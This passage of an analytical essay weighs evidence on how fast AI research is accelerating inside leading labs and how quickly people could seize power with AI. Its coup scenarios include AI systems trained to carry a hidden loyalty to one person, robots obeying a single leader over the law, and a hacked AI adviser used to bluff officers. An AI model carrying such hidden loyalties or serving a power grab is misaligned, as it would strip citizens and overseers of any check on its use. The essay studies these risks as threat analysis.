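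The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long it works on them. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. An agent also doesn't succeed at everything below its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

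METR's estimates rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The rate of growth depends on where the trend line starts. The first three rows below come from the revised estimates that METR published in January 2026. The four-month figure comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and other 2026 readings are close to it. The last two columns are simple arithmetic, and the final one extends each trend from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a person's working year.

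| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to reach a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 3.7 years |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 2.5 years |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.7 years |
| Common reading in 2026 | About 4 months | 8 times | 2.3 years |

The 89-day figure is the least reliable. METR had re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier series, and in March 2026 it corrected an error that had inflated its estimates for recent models by up to about a fifth.

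A statistical problem affects all four trends. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty. It found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rises almost as METR assumes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Leading models passed through the easier range in the period from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a trend line fitted to those years probably overstates how fast underlying ability grew.

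The tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions and an automatic test of success, and the people whose times serve as the baseline were new to the project. Someone who knows a codebase well may do the same job in a fraction of the time. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running a test.

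METR has warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody could tell from the chart whether growth had sped up after Mythos Preview. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November to address this, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker where a task requires judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results matter for takeoff, because an AI that does research without people has to judge which ideas and results are good.

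### An index that has climbed at a steady rate

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on how long tasks take people. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's series also sped up in October 2024, by 40%. Epoch AI notes that this was roughly when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to put more effort into reinforcement learning. The size of the change is uncertain because Epoch AI has little confidence in its scores from before 2023.

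Since September 2024 the index has risen in a straight line, at a rate Epoch AI estimates at 14 points a year. This is compatible with exponential growth in METR's chart. Among the models METR tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five points on the index, so 14 points a year correspond to a doubling roughly every four months. An intelligence explosion would make the index rise faster, and publicly released models had not clearly shown such an acceleration by the autumn of 2026.

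But unreleased models matter more than public ones. Companies use their newest systems internally for months before release, and any speedup that AI gives to AI research would appear inside those companies first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the related point that public benchmarks measure what the systems can do, but not how much they are speeding up AI development.

### The doubling inside Anthropic

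In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising, had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure could contain errors that outsiders can't find. The share of work Claude leads could also rise without an equal increase in the speed of research.

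In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company treats an AI-driven doubling of the pace as a warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public text with what METR disclosed about the private version. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

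Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and efficiency, and staff surveys. They also interviewed about 15 people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of those who worked on it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

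The measured part of this conclusion is that Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of earlier progress in one. METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute did not cause this. The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration is a judgement. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts AI's share at about 80%, while METR's public summary says only that AI likely caused a majority of it.

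Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the doubling becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI.) With the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the trend otherwise stayed the same. Three of Anthropic's unreleased models completed their training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

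Some of the acceleration may have other causes. Ramez Naam, a technology writer and one of the main critics of fast-takeoff forecasts, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR's finding counts against training compute as the explanation, but companies also spend on staff, data and experiments. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like acceleration. It also warns that the index favours tasks with checkable answers. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

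Staff impressions of their own productivity add little evidence. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's best internal model put themselves at about 12 times their normal productivity, on average. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that such surveys gave little evidence about overall risk, because of small samples, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. A controlled experiment would be better, but METR's own trial with software developers probably understates the speed-up. METR reported in February 2026 that some developers would no longer take part, or left out the tasks where they expected AI to help most, because they did not want to work without it.

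METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute, experiments or data that seemed likely to stop progress over the next 12 months. This is weak evidence against the objection that AI researchers would run out of chips for experiments. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it got more information, and Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version.

### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

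In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction is an important qualification. A second OpenAI report, published on 18 November, estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, so the agents still failed or needed help on most of them.

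Agents complete 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35% of assignments to launch one and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain part of the improvement. If researchers had learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, the success rates would overstate the models' ability. The rates could also understate it, since people tend to give harder work to an assistant that has proved capable.

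The ideas behind new models still come mainly from people. Researchers on the main training run for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited every central idea to humans. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Colleagues who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

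Naam uses these data to argue that the well-known charts exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that agents doing real research succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and about nine minutes long at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible assignments. Projecting from the Epoch index to METR's scale would give roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implies.

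Part of this gap arises because METR's times are for people new to the task, and an expert on the project might need only a tenth as long. That still leaves a gap of about threefold, and more for Google. A fixed gap would only delay the forecasts, because at a doubling every four months AI would close even a 33-fold gap in about 20 months. Naam's point about the growth rate is a more serious problem for the forecasts, since no fixed delay would correct them if real-world horizons grew more slowly than the benchmark. But his comparison covers four months, the mix of tasks was changing, and success rates on longer tasks more than doubled between March and October. The comparison gives good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of real work, but it covers too short a period to establish a slower trend.

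### How automation can rise while progress stays steady

In October, OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. But the company's index of its models' capability has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, not much more than the 14 points Epoch measures across the industry, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two rates cover different periods and use different versions of the index, so the difference between them means little.

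One reason is an old rule from computing called Amdahl's law. If AI does part of a job instantly and people need as long as before for the rest, the remaining human work sets the pace:

*greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the work automated)*

| Share of the work automated | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
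| 99% | 100 times |

Going from 1% to 26% automation barely changes the pace, while going from 95% to 99% multiplies it by five. Measured progress could therefore change little through most of the automation and then change abruptly near the end. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an actual case in which human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code.

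The table assumes that people get no faster at the work they still do. People at Anthropic told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone, which is how the pace could double while Claude led only about a quarter of the work.

As output grows, each unit can also become less valuable. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, has modelled why a large rise in code need not bring a similar rise in research. A commenter on Kwa's model gives a simple case. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every result needs both kinds of work in fixed proportion. Then even if coding took no time, the number of results could at most double. If the amount of code grew fivefold, much of the extra would go into testing ideas that people would not previously have thought worth testing. Others at METR disagree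 with Kwa's assumptions.

Diminishing returns have a similar effect, because a company has to keep increasing its research effort just to maintain its pace. If AI provides the growth in effort that new staff used to provide, automation rises while the pace stays level. For this reason, METR's staff had thought a clear acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, which gives their finding more weight.

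Anthropic's pace of progress could double even if the loop was too weak to sustain acceleration alone, because the company's outside inputs were still growing. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of September 2026, the loop did not yet sustain itself. But METR's results suggest that AI contributes more at the leading companies than public data had indicated, and a new estimate that included the unreleased models might put the loop closer to sustaining itself.

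### Forecasts and the argument for slow adoption

METR's report made forecasters who already expected fast progress more worried. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* reports that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. He takes this possibility seriously but was not giving a median date. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and estimated that Claude would lead most internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues' September 2026 paper cites tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI could automate research projects that last months.

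In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), published forecasts with much later dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The institute set a demanding standard, under which AI must outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A company could automate its AI research long before AI met that standard, so forecasts of 2028 for automated research and 2050 for general intelligence could both be right. The survey also took place before METR's visit to Anthropic, and the institute has warned that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

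When AI progress has surprised forecasters recently, it has been faster than they expected. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these questions closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. These surprises aren't a reason to trust the shortest forecasts, most of which extrapolate from a year or less of data from a single company.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects do not arrive at the pace of its capabilities. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes progress in AI methods from the products built on them, and both from adoption, which is limited by how fast organisations and laws change. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where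 mistakes are dangerous and regulators or customers demand proof of safety. On this view, even a sudden advance in a laboratory would take decades to transform the economy. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that the models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the move to test them.

The argument is persuasive for hospitals, courts and power grids. It is weaker for AI research, where the developers are also the users and don't need outside approval. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than the month before. Slow adoption across most of the economy also might not protect people if a military command or a ministry adopted AI quickly, because that could give a small group or a misaligned system the access it needed.

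### How soon outsiders would see a fast takeoff

One doubling of pace at one company is not enough to show that a fast takeoff has begun, because progress can jump and then settle at the new rate, as it did across the industry in 2024. A clearer sign would be equal gains arriving at ever shorter intervals while staff and compute grew no faster than before. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain on the Epoch index takes a little over four months. If the next five points took two months and the five after that took one, the speedup would be hard to explain by ordinary causes such as catching up or a bigger budget.

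Changes in the kind of work AI does would provide earlier evidence. METR's staff might start to find AI-designed tests useful, or researchers might credit AI with most of the central ideas in a new model. Agents would also have to finish long tasks with little correction. OpenAI's account of GPT-6.2 Astra contains a first hint of a shift toward AI supplying the central ideas, but the other changes had not appeared by November 2026.

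Almost all of this evidence is inside the companies. METR publishes time horizons only for models that are already public, and a full evaluation takes at least a week or two. Revenue offers a partial independent check. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which was growing fast, became a larger share of the total. Revenue also would not reveal a takeoff that happened between releases, because it comes only after a company sells access to a model.

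AI companies have begun to disclose more. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track and publish indicators of self-improvement. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report with the company's analysis. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Both reasons would grow stronger as a takeoff accelerated, so companies may be least willing to publish when the information matters most.

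Anthropic's case gives a rough measure of the delay. The acceleration that METR found dates from October 2025, and the public received an independent estimate of it on 5 November 2026, about 13 months later. Some of that time was unavoidable, because it takes several new models to confirm a change in trend. METR also agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders learned this 16 weeks after that date, even though Anthropic had invited the reviewers in. If full automation brought three years' progress within four months, as Forethought's model allows, then with the same 16-week delay the public would hear of the start of the jump when it was nearly over.

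## Timing a seizure of power by people

A military coup can be over in one night, while an elected leader may need ten or twenty years to remove the checks on his office. AI could shorten both by replacing the people whose cooperation they need and by shaping what everyone else believes. Most of these routes take far longer to prepare than to carry out, so the time outsiders have to respond depends mainly on whether they can see and recognise the preparation.

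### Coups without AI

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, presented a widely used list of coups. They define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive. In the updated data, they count an attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. That is an average of roughly one attempt per country every 25 years.

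The success rate does not carry over to AI scenarios. The definition excludes a president who shuts down parliament, because that unseats no executive, and the head of an AI company, because that person is outside the state.

The list gives the date of each attempt but not its length, and the seven-day rule is a definition, so neither shows how long an attempt typically takes. Some well-documented cases give a rough idea.

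| Attempt | First open move to outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal, April 1974 | About 18 hours | Succeeded |
| Spain, February 1981 | About 18 hours | Failed |
| Soviet Union, August 1991 | About 3 days | Failed |
| Turkey, July 2016 | Overnight | Failed |
| Niger, July 2023 | About a day | Succeeded |

These are observed times, but five famous cases don't make an average.

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why coups end so quickly. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* describes his evidence, which covers coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and includes hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. According to War on the Rocks, Singh tested and rejected the ideas that coups are battles, which the stronger side wins, or elections, which the more popular side wins. He concluded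 that coups depend on coordination, with officers backing the side they expect to win, even if they dislike it. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that people on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup is succeeding, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

Plotters therefore try to create the belief that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", and Australian Outlook describes it as bluffing senior officers into thinking that most of the army has defected. In an invented example, ten commanders control an army, and eight of them prefer the government. None wants to fight the others, so each will support whichever side he expects most of the rest to support. One night the other two take the radio station and announce that the army has changed the government. The eight hear no objection, because each is waiting for the others to react.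 If each takes the silence for consent, all eight support the coup, and the government falls by morning even though most of the commanders preferred it.

This is why a few battalions can be enough. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Davidson describes how plotters make the claim believable. They seize important buildings, threaten the commanders who might contradict them, and avoid boasts nobody would believe. Some call a meeting of the top generals, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

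The bluff fails if the other side can still speak to the public. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, President Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk, a channel the plotters had not yet shut down. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that the plotters also made a mistake by having a newsreader read their anonymous statement, which lacked credibility.

Even a successful bluff may not last. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because discontent was so widespread. The government needed the rest of society to keep the country running, but sufficiently capable AI could remove that need.

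### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's martial law of December 2024 shows how much can depend on individual soldiers. President Yoon Suk Yeol already held office, so he was trying to remove the checks on his power. Under the constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it, so Yoon had to keep the 300-seat Assembly from reaching 151 votes.

| Local time, 3–4 December | Event |
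|---|---|
| 10.27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 11.00 p.m. | A decree takes effect that bans political activity, including the Assembly's, and puts the media under military control |
| About 11.50 p.m. | The first helicopters carrying special forces land at the Assembly |
| 12.33 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| 1.01 a.m. | All 190 lawmakers present vote to end martial law |
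| 4.27 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will lift it |

The vote came 2 hours and 34 minutes after the declaration and 28 minutes after soldiers entered the building. Police had restricted access to the grounds, and some lawmakers climbed the fence to get in. Staff piled furniture against the doors while crowds gathered outside.

Several officers also held back. The helicopters needed clearance to enter restricted airspace over the capital, and an officer at the Capital Defense Command who did not know the purpose of the flight withheld it for about 40 minutes. The delay was longer than the 28 minutes between the soldiers' entry and the vote. The head of the special forces, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon ordered him by phone to break down the door and drag people out, and that he did not obey. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that his commander gave him a similar order, and that he told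 the troops following him to stay on the far side of a bridge. The deputy head of the intelligence service said he refused to help track down politicians for arrest.

Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers, but the Constitutional Court found that he had. When it dismissed him in April 2025, the court attributed the quick vote to resistance by citizens and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly.

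Prosecutors said Yoon was discussing martial law with senior officials by March 2024, about nine months before he declared it. In August an opposition lawmaker, Kim Min-seok, publicly warned that the government was preparing it, and the president's office dismissed the claim. People had more than three months to respond if that warning counts as the first visible sign, but only a few hours if the sign had to be one that most people would believe.

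If the president had used machines that obeyed only the president, none of the refusals in this account would have happened. The crowd and the lawmakers would still have been there, but they would have had 40 minutes less and faced a force that carried out orders without delay.

### Four military routes

Forethought describes four ways someone could use military AI to take over a state. It doesn't say how long each would take, so the times below are inferences from its scenarios and from coups without AI.

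| Route | Slowest step | Likely length of the seizure | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command structure loyal to one person | Deploying autonomous forces: years | Hours, or a gradual slide | Contracts, command rules, resignations |
| Secret loyalty | Passing the loyalty into military systems and deploying them: years | Hours | Perhaps traces in training records |
| Hacking of military AI | The military's own deployment: years | Hours | Perhaps earlier intrusions |
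| Rapid, secret build-up of force | Building factories and robots: months to years | Days or weeks | The industry, but perhaps not its purpose |

The first route needs no deception. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival buys robots to replace its soldiers, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Davidson told AXRP that US law, read line by line, might not forbid such an army, although he thinks it would violate the intention of the constitution.

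He also doubts that such a president would stage a dramatic coup, because it would suit the president better to use little force and appear legitimate. The president might ignore a court ruling, then send drones to break up the resulting protest, and later jail an official who refuses an order. The seizure would then happen gradually, and the point of no return may be the day enough robots entered service.

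If AI systems are secretly loyal to one person, outsiders may see no warning before the seizure of power. In a fictional scenario from Forethought, Nathan Reeves heads a US government AI project launched in 2030. He replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer to him, then has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every later generation. No outside organisation has AI good enough to detect it. The military deploys drones, tanks and communications networks designed by these systems, and when the president moves towards war, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House.

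Davidson expects the loyalty to be hard to hide and hard to pass on to military systems, two problems that a head of state acting openly would not have. A company could not be sure that its staff or customers would never find the loyalty, and if anyone kept a copy of the system, a test invented five years later might expose it. A general-purpose model would also not control weapons directly. It would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems that work together, keep them all controllable by the plotters, and get the designs past military reviewers who already worry about foreign spies. Davidson thinks this might be impossible.

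Hacking lets the plotters use forces that someone else deployed. In Forethought's example, a president and a few senior officials have sole access to the best AI for cyber offence. When the legislature opposes the president, he disables some military robots, takes over others and imposes martial law. An attacker would have to break into many systems at once. That is more plausible if AI from one company designed most of them, because they might share weaknesses.

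None of these three routes requires a fully automated army. Davidson suggests that having 10% of military systems secretly loyal to one person could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. How military systems behave by default in such a crisis therefore matters as much as whether some are secretly loyal.

The fourth route bypasses the military. Today, raising a private army takes many people a long time, and the authorities would notice and stop it. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates its own research, makes years of technological progress in months, and builds a huge base of factories and robots with trillions of dollars in revenue and investment. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key officials and patrol the capital. The drones might take only days or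 weeks to build, but the factories must be built first, and even optimistic estimates of how long industry would take to double in size run to months. The public would see the factories going up but could not easily tell a factory for delivery drones from one that could switch to weapons overnight.

AI could also help with an ordinary coup, and this might need the least preparation. In another Forethought scenario, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few plotters hack it and use it to tell all of them at the same moment that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This is the same bluff Singh describes, but the plotters don't need a radio station. Each officer gets the message privately, from a system he trusts, and may never learn how many colleagues oppose the coup.

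### How fast armed forces are automating

The estimate that deployment would take years is based on how slowly armed forces usually buy weapons. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that major weapons programmes are now expected to deliver a first usable version almost 12 years after they start. Replicator, an effort to field weapons faster, began in August 2023 and aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It had delivered hundreds by the deadline.

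War shortens these times. Ukraine had almost no drone industry when Russia invaded in 2022, and its government says the country made more than two million drones in 2024. People still flew most of them, so this is evidence about how fast hardware can spread, but not about how fast an army could replace its soldiers.

Robots that could replace infantry are much further off. The main obstacle is that today's humanoids can't fight, and nobody knows how long that will take to change. Production is a smaller obstacle to a force of a few battalions, because a battalion has at most about a thousand soldiers. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. If output doubled every year, it would pass a million a year in 2032.

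Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report, discussed this objection in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She agrees that military procurement can be very slow, but points out that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years because the United States feared that Germany would get the bomb first. She also worries that an institution with little practice at vetting AI could hold back for years and then deploy it all at once in a crisis, and she would be more comfortable with a steady, moderate pace. She adds that time does not guarantee careful checks, because if one company's AI were far ahead of the rest, only that company's own systems would be good enough to inspect it.

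Software spreads through armed forces much faster than weapons do. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense gave about three million military, civilian and contract staff access to a platform for commercial AI, which at first ran Google's Gemini. Those systems draft documents and answer questions, and do not command anything. But the hacked-adviser scenario requires only that officers come to rely on such tools, so it could become possible years before the scenarios that need robots.

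The rules for using AI can change faster still. In January 2026 the department directed that its AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, giving the military six months to phase them out, and the department moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic went to court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order, saying that it included similar limits.

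The dispute was about contract terms, and nobody involved was planning a coup, but it shows that a government can renegotiate the limits on military AI within weeks and replace a supplier within months. Once autonomous hardware is in service, a software update could change whose orders it follows. The public learned of the disagreement because Anthropic refused. If it had agreed, outsiders might have seen only a routine contract amendment.

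### Removing the checks on an elected leader

An executive coup, in which a sitting leader removes the limits on his power, has usually taken years. Davidson gives Venezuela and Hungary as examples on the AXRP podcast.

In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez took office in February 1999, and voters approved a new constitution that December. A military coup removed him in April 2002 but collapsed within two days. In 2004 his allies enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats, and in 2009 a referendum abolished term limits. In December 2015, under Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, the opposition still won control of the legislature. The Supreme Court then blocked the legislature's laws, and in August 2017 a new assembly of government supporters took over its powers. This neutralised the last major national check on the government, eighteen and a half years after Chávez took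 office. US forces seized Maduro in January 2026, but his vice-president took over.

Hungary's government moved faster at first. Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in April 2010, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes. A new constitution took effect in January 2012, and the government lowered the retirement age for judges, which emptied many senior posts. By March 2013 it had also rewritten the electoral law and narrowed the powers of the Constitutional Court, so most of the legal changes took three years. In 2022 the European Parliament declared that Hungary was no longer a full democracy. But Orbán lost the election of April 2026 and left office, so sixteen years of weakening checks had not reached the point of no return.

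Elections, terms of office and the turnover of judges set the pace in both countries. AI can't bring an election forward, but it could help a leader win one and get more done in each term. Forethought points out that governments hold many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch far more people and prosecute opponents selectively. He could also replace officials who might refuse an order or alert the press, including those who run elections. In Forethought's scenario, a head of state with sole access to superhuman political advice wins landslides, launches a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power, uses it to claim emergency powers, and dissolves the legislature.

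How long a seizure of power takes depends on the starting point. Davidson thinks the leaders of Russia and China have already completed half or more of the steps, so AI would have less left to do there. A leader in a strong democracy would need longer. Outsiders could see almost everything the leader did, since laws, appointments and dismissals are public, but they would have difficulty agreeing on what it meant. Each step may be legal, and Davidson notes that people tend to call the process an executive coup only near its end.

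### Money, growth and information

Power could also become concentrated without anyone seizing an office. Hadshar describes one way governments could stop needing their citizens. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would disappear, and people could no longer strike.

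She compares this to countries that depend on oil revenue. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong when the oil money came, which would be good news for today's democracies. But if the reason was that oil provided only 30% of its revenue, they may be less safe, since AI could eventually provide nearly all of theirs.

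The slowest step is automating most paid work. In the fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, AI companies provide most US federal tax revenue by 2032, three years after the first system that can do AI research as well as people. The three-year interval is an assumption. In 2024, taxes on personal income and payrolls supplied more than four-fifths of federal revenue. Governments publish such figures regularly, so the change would be easy to follow. Hadshar also suggests that if AI automates office work before manual work, manual workers could gain bargaining power for a time and use it to strengthen institutions.

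A company or country might also outgrow everyone else. 80,000 Hours notes that no country today earns more than about a quarter of world income and no company earns even 1%. The time needed to dominate can be calculated from an assumed growth rate. In the table, the rest of the world is assumed to grow by 3% a year.

| Assumed yearly growth | Country: from a quarter to half of world output | Country: to 99% | Company: from 1% to half | Company: to 99% |
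|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 years | 87 years | 70 years | 140 years |
| 30% | 5 years | 24 years | 20 years | 39 years |
| 100% | 2 years | 9 years | 7 years | 14 years |

Even an economy that doubled every year would need most of a decade to reach 99% of world output, which Hadshar mentions as an example of dominance. Reaching half could happen much sooner. In the scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US economy triples by 2035 while other countries stagnate, which would raise its share from a quarter to half. Such growth would be impossible to hide. Other countries could respond by withholding materials or building up their own AI. The calculation assumes they do neither, so it gives a minimum time.

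Control over what people believe works more gradually. Hadshar expects people to rely on AI to filter the news, because there will be too much of it and events will move too fast. A company or government that slanted these systems could hide its own rise. She worries less about the general public than about groups that check power, such as journalists and courts. The interviewer for 80,000 Hours objected that people have feared misinformation with every new medium, and cited research finding that most people still get their news from mainstream sources. Hadshar accepts that things may turn out fine, and that AI could make fact-checking easier for everyone. But she worries that the powerful would have better models, more data and more computing power than anyone trying to check on them.

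Slanted information alone is unlikely to be enough to seize power, but it could hide the signs of every other route and lengthen the response delay, as in the Apex scenario.

### Which routes need an intelligence explosion

Many of the fastest scenarios assume that AI improves itself very rapidly and gives one group an enormous lead. Hadshar says only some routes to power depend on this. A company would need a large intelligence explosion to secretly build a robot army and overthrow the government, and she thinks it would also need one to outgrow the world economy. If AI progress stays gradual, competitors keep up and these routes mostly stop being viable.

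A head of state who makes military AI personally loyal doesn't need such a lead, and the government could be buying from several equally good companies. It is enough that democratic checks are already weakening and the companies fail to agree on terms that would prevent it. That agreement could be hard to reach. In the dispute of February 2026, another supplier had a deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The state's dependence on AI revenue doesn't require an explosion either, and would probably come late, after a gradual transition. Control of information may even matter more if progress is slow, because its effects take time to build up.

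Secret loyalties and hacking fall in between. Both depend on the plotters having better AI than the people looking for them. A large intelligence explosion would give them that advantage, but a lead of some months with poor security might also be enough.

The forecasts of takeoff speed therefore matter for only some of the routes. If software progress stalled, the chance of a sudden corporate coup would fall sharply, while the risk from a president with loyal robots would depend on how fast armies automate and how well they write the rules. Hadshar grants that existing institutions could probably respond in time if the world kept changing at its present pace, but she doesn't expect it to, even without an intelligence explosion.

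### If almost everyone would oppose it

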